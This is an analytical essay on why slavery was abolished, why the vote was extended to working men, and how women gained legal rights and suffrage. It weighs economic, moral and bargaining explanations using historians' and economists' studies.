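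The effect of the revolt is also hard to separate from that of the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to many middle-class men. Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England, including Baptists, Methodists and Quakers) now made up about 21 per cent of voters, and they supplied most of the movement's organizers and money. Between 140 and 200 candidates who had pledged to support emancipation won seats that year. The new government still hesitated until abolitionists delivered over 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in the country.

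The 1833 act began freeing more than 800,000 people but required them to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for several years. Parliament ended apprenticeship in 1838 after another campaign. The act also gave the owners £20 million in compensation and gave the enslaved people nothing. The compensation was about 5 per cent of Britain's GDP, and the government finished repaying the loan only in 2015, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on an economics blog. The post defends compensation as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. Most abolitionists had opposed it because it implied that owning people had been legitimate, but Parliament was full of rich men who did not want a precedent for taking property without payment. The owners could no longer prevent abolition, but they still had enough bargaining power to largely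 determine its terms.

### Was slavery already failing?

The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation for abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the West Indian colonies became less profitable after American independence, while British manufacturers, whose growth slavery had helped to finance, came to prefer free trade. On his account, the abolitionists attacked an institution that British capitalism no longer depended on.

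Later historians tested the claim of decline against trade and production figures. The main works disputing it are Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) and David Eltis's *Economic Growth and the Ending of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (1987). Kaufmann and Pape, who draw on both, report that world sugar production set a record in 1805. British colonies then grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar, British ships had carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic since 1791, and both shares were rising. The decline came after abolition. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in competing slave economies. By 1850 Britain's share of the world's sugar had dropped to 15 per cent.

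These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that economic causes were ending slavery, since the same causes should have affected Cuba and Brazil. Brown also knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, the historian Wyman-McCarthy considers the claim about falling profits disproved, but says that Williams's point about free-market ideas lasted longer.

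Another economic explanation is consistent with the figures, because a profitable trade can still lose its political protection. Industry and commerce enlarged a class of people who had money, education and eventually votes, but owned no slaves. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he would look to this change if he had to defend an economic explanation, and he thinks historians have not settled how abolition and the Industrial Revolution were connected. The growth of this class explains who had the power to end slavery, but not why they wanted to, since many of them benefited from cheap sugar and trade with the colonies.

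### What Britain gave up

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain 1.78 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They count government spending and the business Britons lost because their country had left the trade and its rivals had not.

| Loss | Yearly average, per cent of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal effort | 0.05 |
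| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs revenue | 0.08 |
| The slave trade and supplies for it | 0.55 |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24 |
| Total as published | 1.78 |

The estimate of 1.78 per cent is uncertain and may be too high. Its eight items add up to 1.95 per cent. The difference equals the figure for West African exports, so perhaps Kaufmann and Pape left these out of the total to avoid counting some goods twice. More importantly, spending on suppression and compensation came to only 0.14 per cent a year, and most of the rest is lost trade. A merchant who could no longer sell to slave traders could put his ships and money to some other use. Unless Kaufmann and Pape subtracted what people earned that way, their estimate overstates the loss.

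The choice of measure also affects how exceptional Britain looks. Kaufmann and Pape compare their total with rich countries' foreign aid, excluding aid that recipients had to spend in the donor country, which averaged 0.23 per cent of national product between 1975 and 1996. Britain's effort was about eight times as large, though it was smaller if one counts only government spending. But about 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and it caused quarrels with France and the United States.

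Many Britons knew that abolition would cost them money. The 769 Sheffield cutlers who petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 expected abolition to reduce their exports. From 1835 to 1846, consumers paid at least £5 million a year extra for sugar because import duties protected the British colonies from slave-grown competition. But their willingness to pay was limited. In 1846 Parliament removed the difference in duties between colonial and slave-grown sugar, and demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil rose sharply.

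The navy's antislavery patrols lasted longer. Marginal Revolution describes research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that the patrols occupied over 14 per cent of the fleet at their peak, around 1850. After examining parliamentary votes on ending the patrols, they concluded that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons. Kaufmann and Pape emphasize elections instead. The two main parties were so evenly matched that a shift among Dissenters could decide who governed, and few voters felt as strongly on the other side. Both accounts could be true, because a politician who fears abolitionist voters is responding to their convictions even if he doesn't share them.

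### Why belief turned into action

Conviction only partly explains abolition, because many people had long disapproved of slavery without acting against it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Brown compares them to people today who think eating meat is wrong and eat it anyway. He thinks an explanation has to show why some people started to act in the 1780s.

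Brown's answer begins with the American Revolution. Colonists who resisted Parliament's taxes appealed to natural rights, and Benezet and other Quakers asked why slaves did not have them too. British writers mocked slaveholders for demanding liberty, and Americans replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side intended to free anyone, but most people had thought of slavery as part of how the world worked, and the two sides had begun to treat it as something for which particular people were to blame. If supporting slavery was shameful, opposing it could earn a person or a nation credit, which is the "moral capital" of Brown's title.

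After Britain lost the war in 1783, some of its leaders wondered what was wrong with the empire, and people with different aims found a use for antislavery. Evangelicals in the Church of England hoped to make piety respectable, and Quakers wanted to affirm what set them apart. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important English campaigner, was in his mid-twenties when the movement began and wanted to make a name for himself. Brown does not regard any of them as insincere. He thinks people usually take up a cause because it connects with other things they care about.

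Religious fear also made the cause more urgent. Many Dissenters and evangelicals believed that God punished nations for their sins, and some saw the loss of America as such a punishment. Dissenters, who had to pay tithes to the Church of England and could not attend the universities, also saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Church as a single corrupt establishment. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the movement owed more to this wish to reform England than to a belief in the equal worth of all human beings. This weakens the discovery explanation but does not refute it, because people who acted against slavery out of fear of God's anger must already have thought it a sin.

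If British reformers discovered a moral truth, it was a limited one. Brown says that nearly all of them expected freed people to keep working much as before, that almost everyone on the European side believed in some form of racial inferiority, and that none of them really asked enslaved people what they wanted.

Arguments seem to have had little effect on people who owned slaves. In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson studied the arguments of white abolitionists in the United States. They appealed to abstract principles such as the Golden Rule and the equality of all people before God, but defenders of slavery accepted those principles and denied that they ruled out slavery. Asking slaveholders to imagine themselves as slaves failed for similar reasons, since people who believed that some were fit for slavery didn't include themselves. Looking for the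 most coherent set of moral beliefs didn't clearly help either, because both sides started from much the same beliefs about race, authority and the Bible. Anderson puts more weight on mass resistance by enslaved people.

Her evidence comes from one country, and slaveholders were the hardest audience for abolitionists to persuade. British campaigners mostly addressed people who owned no slaves and who could overrule slaveholders through Parliament. In the American South, slaveholders controlled the state governments, and it took a war to free their slaves. Moral argument may therefore do more to recruit bystanders than to convert people who profit from a practice. If so, its success depends on whether the bystanders have power over those who profit.

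### Would slavery have ended anyway?

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) draws on Brown to argue that abolition was contingent. MacAskill attributes the rise of a successful campaign in Britain, and not in any earlier slave society, partly to the activism of a small group of Quakers. He gives most weight to Benjamin Lay, an eccentric who had seen slavery in Barbados and staged theatrical protests against Quaker slave owners. Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown emphasizes the contingency of the unusual moment after the American Revolution, while MacAskill also emphasizes the contingency of activists' choices.

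Brown's statements vary in strength. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes leading to abolition were "actually very unlikely", but in the *Asterisk* interview he denies only that abolition was inevitable or a natural part of modernization. He is most confident that the movement might never have begun. He thinks legislation against slavery became far more likely once the movement existed. This is plausible, because abolitionists kept campaigning for about fifty years and could wait for governments to change. Someone can agree with Brown about how the movement began and still think that slavery would have ended in some other way.

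Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill credits moral reformers with what revolution, war and payments to slave owners achieved. He notes that the book never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian Revolution, or Abraham Lincoln. MacAskill says in the book that he deliberately tells only part of the story. Enslaved people resisted in every period, so he thinks resistance cannot explain the timing of abolition. That is a fair reason for studying the Quakers, but it only partly answers the objection, because resistance was more successful at some times than at others. In Haiti it ended slavery more than a decade before Britain banned the trade. To show that slavery might have survived, MacAskill would need to rule out revolts and wars, as well as other reform movements, as causes of its end.

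British pressure did a great deal to end the slave trade to Brazil, but Brown goes too far in saying that no country abolished slavery independently of the British Empire's example or force. Haiti, France in 1794 and several northern American states all acted before Britain freed any colonial slaves by law. Brown himself thinks that Massachusetts might have outlawed slavery even without the American Revolution. France abolished slavery again in 1848 amid the enthusiasm of another revolution, and Kaufmann and Pape find that British pressure had little to do with it.

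These cases make a world with slavery everywhere seem less likely, but they do not show that slavery would have disappeared everywhere. Brown disputes the common view that machines would have made slaves useless. He argues that owners have also used slaves as servants, soldiers and officials and for sex, and that none of these uses depends on farming or simple manual work. Twentieth-century history supports his argument, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both had industrial economies and forced millions of people to work.

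### The evidence from a single movement

Abolition may have been inevitable even though only one lasting movement against slavery ever arose. If industrial society naturally turned people against slavery, several countries should have started such movements on their own, but the British campaign soon influenced every other country that might have done so. Denmark passed a law against its slave trade as early as 1792, partly because its officials expected Britain and France to abolish theirs and then put pressure on smaller nations. After a few decades, nobody could have observed a second independent movement even if one had been about to begin.

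An example with invented numbers shows how much this weakens the inference. Suppose that under modern conditions antislavery movements start at random, on average once a century. The chance that at least one starts within five hundred years is then 99 per cent. But if the first movement takes forty years to influence the rest of the world, the chance that no independent second one starts in that time is still about 67 per cent. If movements instead start on average once in a thousand years, these chances are 39 and 96 per cent respectively. By Bayes's rule, someone who began with even odds between the two rates and then saw only one movement should give the lower rate a probability of about 59 per cent, so the evidence favours contingency only slightly.

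The period before the 1780s seems to provide stronger evidence, because slave societies existed for thousands of years without producing an abolition movement like Britain's. Slavery, and even widespread unease about it, was therefore not enough to produce one. This history is much weaker evidence about what would have happened after 1800 in countries with newspapers, elections and growing cities, since almost no earlier society had these.

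A better test would be a country that resembled Britain but had not yet felt its influence. The Netherlands in the 1780s comes fairly close. It was rich, commercial and largely Protestant, and it had slave colonies, yet the Dutch started no mass campaign against slavery and did not abolish it in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Wealth and trade were evidently not enough, though the Dutch also had nothing like the British House of Commons for campaigners to petition.

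## The extension of the vote to working men

The House of Commons that freed Britain's colonial slaves in 1833 was the first elected under the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to more of the middle class. Acts in 1867 and 1884 extended it to many working men. Between 1848 and 1919, France, Germany and Sweden moved in several steps to votes for all men and parliaments with real power. Unlike the enslaved people of the Caribbean, working men lived close to the rulers who excluded them and could riot, strike and march on the capital, so their case is a good test of the bargaining explanation. Their gaining the vote is also a puzzle, because a rich minority that shares power with a poor majority can expect to pay higher taxes.

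### Why a promise was not enough

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites gave up their monopoly on power by extending the vote because they wanted to prevent revolution.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that an elite that fears revolution extends the vote because poor people would have no reason to trust a promise of payments, even though payments would cost the elite less. Revolts are hard to organize, and a slump or a lost war makes one possible only for a while. During that time the elite will promise the excluded a great deal, but once the unrest passes, it has no reason to keep paying. The excluded can foresee this, so they may prefer to revolt while they still can. The vote solves the problem because it lets them set taxes even after the threat of revolt has passed.

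As an invented example, suppose the elite earns 60 a year and the masses earn 40. Taxes can move at most 20 from the elite to the masses, because at higher rates people would hide their work from tax collectors. A revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth, leaving the masses with 55 a year and the elite with nothing. Each year there is a one-in-four chance that unrest serious enough for a revolution is possible.

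If the elite offers nothing, the masses get 40 a year and will revolt at the first opportunity. If it promises them the full 20 more, they know they will receive it only in the dangerous years. That adds an average of 5 a year and brings them to 45, so if they care mainly about the long run, they still prefer the 55 from revolution. With the vote, they can collect the 20 every year and have 60. The elite therefore concedes the vote and keeps 40, because a revolution would leave it with nothing.

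A stronger working class may be less likely to get the vote. If unrest were possible in four years out of five, the promise of 20 would be worth 16 a year on average. The masses would then have 56 without a revolution, and the elite could keep its monopoly of power. In this example, promises are enough to prevent a revolution if unrest is possible in more than three years out of four. Acemoglu and Robinson explain Germany this way. It had the largest socialist party in Europe, yet its rulers answered unrest with a welfare state, and parliament could not appoint ministers until the end of the First World War. The explanation fits, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Unless someone can measure independently how often a revolution was possible, a strong labour movement supports the theory whether it wins the vote or only welfare benefits.

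Whether the elite extends the vote also depends on whether it can repress unrest instead. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a revolution always succeeds once people attempt it. Suppose instead that the elite could reliably put down unrest at a cost of 40 in each dangerous year. It would then keep 50 a year on average, more than the 40 it keeps after conceding the vote, so it would refuse to concede. Repression also becomes more attractive as the taxes the elite would face after conceding rise. This may be why the more unequal societies of the Americas were generally slower to extend the vote, although in the original model inequality makes a concession more likely.

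### Riots at home and revolutions abroad

Politicians at the time often gave fear as their reason for reform. Earl Grey, the prime minister whose government introduced the British bill in 1831, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". His statement is weaker evidence that fear drove reform than it seems, because he had to persuade frightened landowners and because his party, the Whigs, had long wanted limited reform.

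The dates of reform are better evidence. In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the Commons saw no need and turned him down. A sharp slump followed, and in 1866 there were riots in London's Hyde Park. The act of 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Swedish Conservatives blocked full male suffrage in 1917 and accepted it late in 1918, after revolutions in Russia and Germany and large protests at home. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a change of heart among the elite cannot explain this timing. Educated Europeans had known the ideas of Rousseau and Thomas Paine since the early nineteenth century, and it is unclear why these ideas would have persuaded the rulers of Germany and Sweden so much later than those of France and Britain.

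Still, a historian can find some unrest before almost any reform. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) tested the link more sharply using the Swing riots, in which English farm labourers burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers. Most of the riots took place between the general election of 1830 and that of 1831, which was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then checked whether reformers gained more seats where there had been more riots nearby.

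The average share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies rose from 43 to 57 per cent between the two elections, and in the simplest estimates the riots account for about half of the rise. But labourers may have rioted most where people already favoured reform, so Aidt and Franck also used travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent. The riots began near there and spread along the roads, so travel time helps predict how many riots a town saw. Estimates based on travel time, and others that compare similar constituencies, are two to five times as large. That would explain all of the rise and possibly more, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful. Its direction is more certain, because the number of riots near a town does not predict how it voted in 1830, before most of the riots happened.

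The voters who lived near the riots seem to have been frightened into supporting reform. But the labourers who frightened them did not get the vote in 1832 or for another fifty years. The act gave it to other people, raising the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to between 4 and 6 per cent, so a threat from one group can win rights for another. Such a limited reform fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model badly because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, a reform that leaves poor people in the minority guarantees them nothing. The Whigs instead hoped that property owners and the new industrial cities would support the existing order once they were represented, and some voters may have hoped that a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the poor.

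Violence also had less effect on politicians than on voters. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied the vote of March 1831, when the Commons approved the bill by 302 to 301. Peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important part. Some members also acted from expedience, especially those from counties that stood to gain seats. Violent unrest had some influence on members when it happened in towns, but not in the countryside. Because the majority was a single vote, any of these influences could have decided the result.

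Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory across Europe from 1820 to 1938. They reasoned that a revolution in one country alarms rulers in nearby countries and encourages their opponents, whatever the state of local opinion. One additional revolutionary event abroad was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It was also associated with a 75 per cent increase in the odds of a major suffrage reform, which would raise a 10 per cent chance of reform in a given year to about 16 per cent. Aidt and Jensen controlled for factors including income, education, war, inequality and the spread of Enlightenment ideas. But news of a revolution also spreads its arguments and the example of people acting on them, which is hard to control for fully, so part of the measured effect may be persuasion or emulation.

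In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues add supporting evidence from Africa to the British and European results. *Conquered or Granted?*, a statistical history of suffrage worldwide, also concludes that poorer classes won the vote by threatening revolution, while women gained it mostly through competition between parties.

The evidence is less clear on what the poor gained from the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson note that British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, and that Sweden had almost no redistribution before 1920 and a good deal afterwards. In *Democratization and the Size of Government*, Aidt and Jensen found that Western European governments between 1820 and 1913 spent more per person where more people could vote. Tax revenue first fell and then rose as the electorate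 grew, but the growth of the electorate may not have caused this, and countries differed a great deal. Poor people may have wanted the vote as much for the respect and freedom it brought as for the money. If so, the model is right about the threat they posed but takes too narrow a view of what they wanted.

### Elites with something to gain

Some elites may have shared power because they expected to benefit. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many members of the British elite disliked politics based on favours and wanted governments to provide public goods, such as clean water and sewers for the growing cities. A candidate who needs 50 votes can win them with jobs and bribes, but one who needs 5,000 would have to spread the same favours a hundred times more thinly, and may do better to offer a sewer that benefits everyone. On this account, a majority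 of the elite can vote for a wider franchise without fearing revolution. The theory explains why reform and public spending went together, but is less helpful in explaining why reforms so often followed riots.

Party competition is another possible motive. In 1866 Benjamin Disraeli, a leading Conservative, helped defeat a Liberal reform bill, and a year later he carried a more radical one. He may have hoped the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt it, because his act enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns and by only 45 per cent in the Conservative countryside, and his party lost the next election. They think both parties considered reform unavoidable and competed to shape it. Disraeli did limit the number of seats that moved from the countryside to the towns. Party rivalry can thus explain the form a reform took even if unrest explains why it came.

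Rulers also needed soldiers. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, and campaigners there demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle". In 1918 the British Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men, partly because many who had fought in the war would otherwise have been unable to vote. But Britain passed three reform acts in the nineteenth century while relying on volunteer soldiers, and Prussia conscripted its men for a century while its voting system gave the rich far more weight than the poor. Conscription was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a wider vote. Aidt and Jensen find some evidence that war triggered suffrage reform, but wars also bring defeat, hunger and mutiny, so it is hard to tell whether governments were rewarding soldiers or afraid of them.

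The early United States is the hardest case for the theory of revolutionary threat, and Acemoglu and Robinson themselves call the American evidence "more mixed". Most states dropped their property requirements for white men in the first half of the nineteenth century, and the historian Donald Ratcliffe finds that this usually happened without widespread popular demand. No state that joined after the original thirteen ever had such a requirement. The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff attribute this to a labour shortage, which led frontier states to compete for settlers, partly by offering the vote. The older states moved more slowly, and some of their politicians wanted to secure the militia's loyalty after the War of 1812.

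This is still bargaining, but with benefits instead of threats. A bargain may also do little for people outside it. In 1821 New York removed most property requirements for white men but kept a high one for Black men, and in 1838 Pennsylvania took the vote away from Black men altogether. Some legislators widened and narrowed the vote in the same reform, which is surprising if Americans were learning that all men deserve a say in government.

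### From votes to other kinds of exclusion

Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning also applies to slavery and other kinds of exclusion, if we suppose that a powerful group decides whether to give a weaker one legal protection or representation, and that both groups mostly pursue their own material interests.

| Factor | Pushes toward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from exploiting the group | Exclusion | Plantation slavery |
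| Cost of including the group | Exclusion | Fear of higher taxes in unequal societies |
| Hostile or exclusive values | Exclusion | US internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War |
| The group's capacity to resist | Inclusion | The revolution in Haiti |
| The group's usefulness as an ally | Inclusion | Frontier states in need of settlers |
| Pressure from other societies | Inclusion | European pressure on the Ottoman slave trade |
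| Inclusive values | Inclusion | British abolitionists |

Industrialization could explain why so many groups gained rights in the same two centuries. It brought workers together in cities, where they could organize more easily. It also shifted the wealth of the rich from land toward factories, which are easier for a mob to wreck and need skilled workers to turn up. This would be the kind of common cause that Huemer said was missing from his opponents' explanations.

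On this view, inclusive values are one cause among several, and they often spread after the concession instead of before it. This could plausibly happen because people who have gained a right can use it to defend their standing, children grow up treating the new rule as normal, and businesses that depended on the old rule, and so had reason to defend it, disappear. The Mormon Church's change of mind about polygamy followed this order, but in British abolition the mass petitions came years before Parliament acted. The suffrage case is probably mixed, since many workers believed in their right to vote long before they got it, while much of the elite came to believe in it only later.

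The table is more useful as a checklist than as a tested theory. It doesn't weight the factors, so someone who already knows the outcome can usually find one to explain it. Some factors overlap and could be counted twice by mistake. If slaves become better able to sabotage their work, for instance, slavery becomes less profitable and resistance more effective. Most of the factors also came from studying abolition and democratization, so those cases cannot provide an independent test. Treating each side as a single group with mainly economic aims leaves out religion and status, which may matter as much. The claim that values follow concessions is more speculative than the list of factors, because it needs evidence about what people believed before and after each reform.

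The philosopher Peter Railton made a related prediction in 1986, which Cofnas quotes with approval. Railton expected an uneven long-run trend toward taking account of the interests of social groups "capable of some degree of mobilization". He is a moral realist, so he and Cofnas agree about the pattern but disagree about whether it has anything to do with moral truth. Buchanan and Powell object that societies have also come to care about groups that could never threaten anyone, including animals. But Railton's wording also covers interests that a mobilized group represents on behalf of others, so the prediction fits British abolition, in which organized voters acted for people who had no vote. This broader reading also makes the prediction much weaker, because almost any group could find organized supporters, and the prediction doesn't specify which ones will.

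### When the threat has passed

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take back the vote after conceding it. Their argument depends on this, because a vote that lasted only as long as the unrest would be no more reliable than a promise. They explain in a footnote that excluding people becomes harder after parties have formed around them.

The earlier example can be used to estimate how costly withdrawing the vote must be to deter the elite. Suppose that the unrest is over and the elite could withdraw the vote until unrest returns, saving 20 in every quiet year. If unrest is possible in one year out of four, the quiet lasts four years on average. The elite would then save about 80, so it gains from withdrawing the vote unless doing so costs more than that. If unrest is possible only once in twenty years, the saving is about 400. The right therefore needs more protection from other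 sources as unrest becomes rarer.

In France that protection was missing at first. The revolution of 1848 gave all men the vote, but in 1850, after the unrest had ended, the assembly took it from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon overthrew the republic the following year. The American South is an even clearer case. After the Civil War, Congress made the Southern states let Black men vote, and federal troops protected them. The troops withdrew in 1877, and between 1890 and 1908 the Southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and similar devices to remove most Black voters from the rolls. The cotton economy still depended on Black workers, but this gave them little political protection because landowners and sheriffs could punish them for refusing to work.

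No British government took the vote back from the men who gained it in 1832, 1867 or 1884, although long quiet periods followed each act. One reason is that having the vote gave these men new ways to defend it. Both main parties soon needed working-class votes, the secret ballot of 1872 made it harder for landlords and employers to punish people for how they voted, and Parliament strengthened the legal position of trade unions. Many people also came to believe that every man was owed the vote.

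The British case cannot show which of these protections mattered most, because British workers never lost the ability to strike. History includes many lulls in unrest, but hardly any cases in which most people in a democracy permanently lost their economic leverage, as they might through automation.

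## Women's legal rights and suffrage

In 1830 a married woman in England or the United States could not own property, sign a contract, keep her own wages or claim custody of her children. By 1900 wives in both countries had nearly the same legal rights as husbands in these matters, and by 1920 many women in both could vote. The Pew Research Center checked 198 countries and territories in 2020 and found none that barred women from voting because of their sex, although some held no national elections.

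The bargaining explanation fits these gains poorly. Braun and Kvasnicka (2010) point out in *Men, Women, and the Ballot* that women did not win the vote by force, and that men did not grant it under an imminent threat of female unrest. Some British suffragettes smashed windows and set fire to empty buildings, but nobody expected them to overthrow the state, whereas rulers had feared that working men might. Women also made up half of every class, so their votes threatened the rich less than poor men's votes had. If bargaining explains women's gains, they must have had some other leverage, or men must have expected to benefit.

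### Fathers, daughters and schools

Wives gained most of their economic rights decades before women could vote, so all-male legislatures elected only by men must have chosen to grant them. Doepke and Tertilt (2009) try to explain this choice in *Women's Liberation*. Under English common law, which the American states inherited, a single woman had almost the same economic rights as a man, but marriage merged her legal identity with her husband's. Legislators undid this in stages. From 1839 English courts could give separated mothers custody of young children, Maine let wives own separate property in 1844, and England passed its main acts on wives' property in 1870 and 1882.

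In Doepke and Tertilt's model, every man would like full power over his own wife but has reasons to want rights for other men's wives. He doesn't want his sons-in-law to treat his daughters badly. He also wants his grandchildren, and the people his children marry, to be well educated. The model assumes that mothers care more than fathers about how well their children do, and several studies have found that families spend more on children when women control the money. In the model, couples who decide jointly therefore have fewer children and educate them better than couples in which the husband decides alone.

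A father who pays for his children's schooling also benefits the families they marry into, but he ignores this benefit when he decides how much to spend. Families therefore educate their children less than men as a group would like. A law that gives all wives more say can correct this. In an invented example, each man loses 10 by sharing power at home, and he gains 4 from better schooling in all the other families when skills hardly affect earnings, or 15 when they matter a great deal. He would always prefer a law that exempted his own household, but no such law is available, so he votes against women's rights in the first case and for them in the second.

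The argument depends on both of its main assumptions. If mothers cared no more than fathers about their children's welfare, giving mothers more power would not increase schooling. If schooling did nothing for the families that children marry into, men would gain too little to give up power at home.

The model predicts that parents will start having fewer children and educating them more, that men will then extend women's rights, and that the fall in fertility and the rise in education will then speed up. The American and English figures roughly fit. The average American woman had almost seven children in 1800 and about 3.5 in 1900, while primary school enrolment rose from under half of children in 1840 to nearly all. In England, school attendance among children aged five to fourteen rose from under 10 per cent in 1850 to about 70 per cent by the end of the century, and fertility fell fastest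 after 1880, around the time of the main property acts.

But England reformed custody in 1839, when few children went to school and families were still about as large as ever. Cities, newspapers and incomes also grew during these decades, so many other theories would predict similar dates. The two countries are also not independent cases, since a House of Commons committee questioned a New York merchant in 1868 about how his state's property law had worked.

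The model fits the evidence better than the rival idea that wives gained rights because they had begun to earn wages. At the end of the century, only 13 per cent of married women in England and fewer than 5 per cent in the United States were in the labour force. Doepke and Tertilt also cite research showing that more women worked in American states without the new property and earnings laws than in states with them.

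As further evidence, they find that reformers increasingly talked about children. Among articles in the London *Times* that mentioned "women's rights", the share that also mentioned education rose from 23 per cent in 1840–69 to 41 per cent in 1870–99. They warn that many of these articles discuss women's rights only in passing. The motives behind such arguments are also unclear, since a politician who said that mothers needed property to feed their children may have been thinking of his own grandchildren or may have thought it wrong to let any child go hungry. Even the men in the model, who have no concern for women outside their own families, are partly altruistic because they care about their daughters.

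If men's interests matter this much, rights that a government imposes before men have reason to want them should be weak in practice. In 1926, Turkey replaced Islamic family law with a code based on Switzerland's. Doepke and Tertilt report that women's position improved markedly in the cities, but most rural families lived much as before.

### Parties that wanted women's votes

The political scientist Dawn Teele tries to explain women's suffrage, which Doepke and Tertilt do not. She begins by separating the ways in which women gained the vote. In *Women & the Vote*, Teele (2020) counts 44 per cent of countries as gradual cases, in which some men could vote before women. In another 28 per cent, a colonial ruler or a conqueror imposed women's suffrage, and 15 per cent gave the vote to all men and women at once. The remaining 14 per cent are mixed cases, often countries that adopted a new constitution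 after a dictatorship.

She argues that in the gradual cases, politicians supported women's suffrage when they faced close competition and expected women to vote for their party. A large suffrage movement gave them information about how women would vote and an organization that could bring new voters to the polls. Ideology mattered less than one might expect. In 32 countries with data, the leaders in office when women gained the vote were almost evenly divided between left, centre and right. In Chile, conservatives hoped that Catholic women would support them.

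In Britain, party competition alone did not win women the vote. When Disraeli and the Liberals were competing over the reform bill of 1867, the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed including women, but only 73 members of the Commons voted for his amendment. By 1914 suffragists had a mass movement and an ally in the new Labour Party. In *Militancy shines on the big screen* (2015), Teele argues that the alliance between Labour and Liberal suffragists was central to getting women into the act of 1918. That act gave the vote only to women over 30, most of whom had to meet a property qualification. Teele's theory explains this restriction well, because Conservatives who could no longer block reform could still try to limit it to the women most likely to support them.

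The arguments for women's suffrage were available early in France, but politicians had little incentive to act on them. Olympe de Gouges published a declaration of the rights of woman there in 1791, and all men could vote from 1848, but women could not until 1944. Many republicans feared that Catholic women would vote as their priests told them. Between the wars, the lower house approved women's suffrage several times, and the Senate blocked it each time. Teele also thinks that French suffragists were more cautious than British or American ones, partly because many women who might have led a movement cared more about preserving the republic than about voting.

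A study of state campaigns by McCammon, Campbell and colleagues found that American suffragists won significant voting rights in 29 states before the constitutional amendment of 1920. Western states led, which Braun and Kvasnicka attribute mainly to the scarcity of women there. Where women were few, men gave up less power by letting them vote, and may also have hoped to attract more women. Most Deep South states, where Democrats faced little competition, refused to ratify the amendment. This fits Teele's theory, but Southern politicians also feared that a federal amendment would reopen the question of Black voting.

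Teele acknowledges that nobody has good figures on the size of suffrage movements across countries and over time. Without those figures, it is hard to test her claim that reform required both a movement and a party that expected to gain from it.

### From national politics to a world norm

Party competition can't explain why so many countries with weak parties and small movements also adopted women's suffrage. Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan (1997), in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, studied when 133 countries adopted it between 1890 and 1990. They used event history analysis to estimate what raises or lowers a country's chance of adopting women's suffrage in a given year. Over the century, international links became more important and national politics and organizations less so. They conclude that governments came to take women's suffrage for granted as part of what it meant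 to be a nation-state. Teele's data fit this conclusion, since every new constitution after 1950 that gave men the vote gave it to women on the same terms.

The national explanations therefore apply mostly to early adopters. A colony that became independent in 1960 did not need rising returns to schooling or a close election to enfranchise women. The many late adopters also add little evidence that societies reach the same moral view on their own. Some may still have been persuaded by argument, and Teele thinks the international suffrage movement put real moral pressure on male politicians. But a statistical link between countries does not show whether they were persuaded or wanted to look modern.

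### The two world wars

Women gained the vote in many countries around the end of each world war. *War and the political zeitgeist* (Hicks 2013) finds that countries that fought external wars in the twentieth century were more than twice as likely to extend the vote to women afterwards, controlling for other common explanations. Teele notes that this result comes mainly from European countries. A chart from Jad Adams's history *Women and the Vote*, published on the Oxford University Press blog (2019), shows the same clustering. The countries that extended the vote in these periods included winners, losers and neutrals, while New Zealand and Australia had done so earlier without a war.

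The traditional explanation for women's suffrage is that women's war work changed men's minds. Feminist historians objected that this belittles the campaigns before the war, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. The British act of 1918 also excluded women under 30, who had done much of the work in munitions factories. France did not give women the vote at the end of the war, although the president of its main suffrage union had told members in 1914 to set aside their political claims and serve their country (Siegel 2023, *The peaceful case for giving women the vote*).

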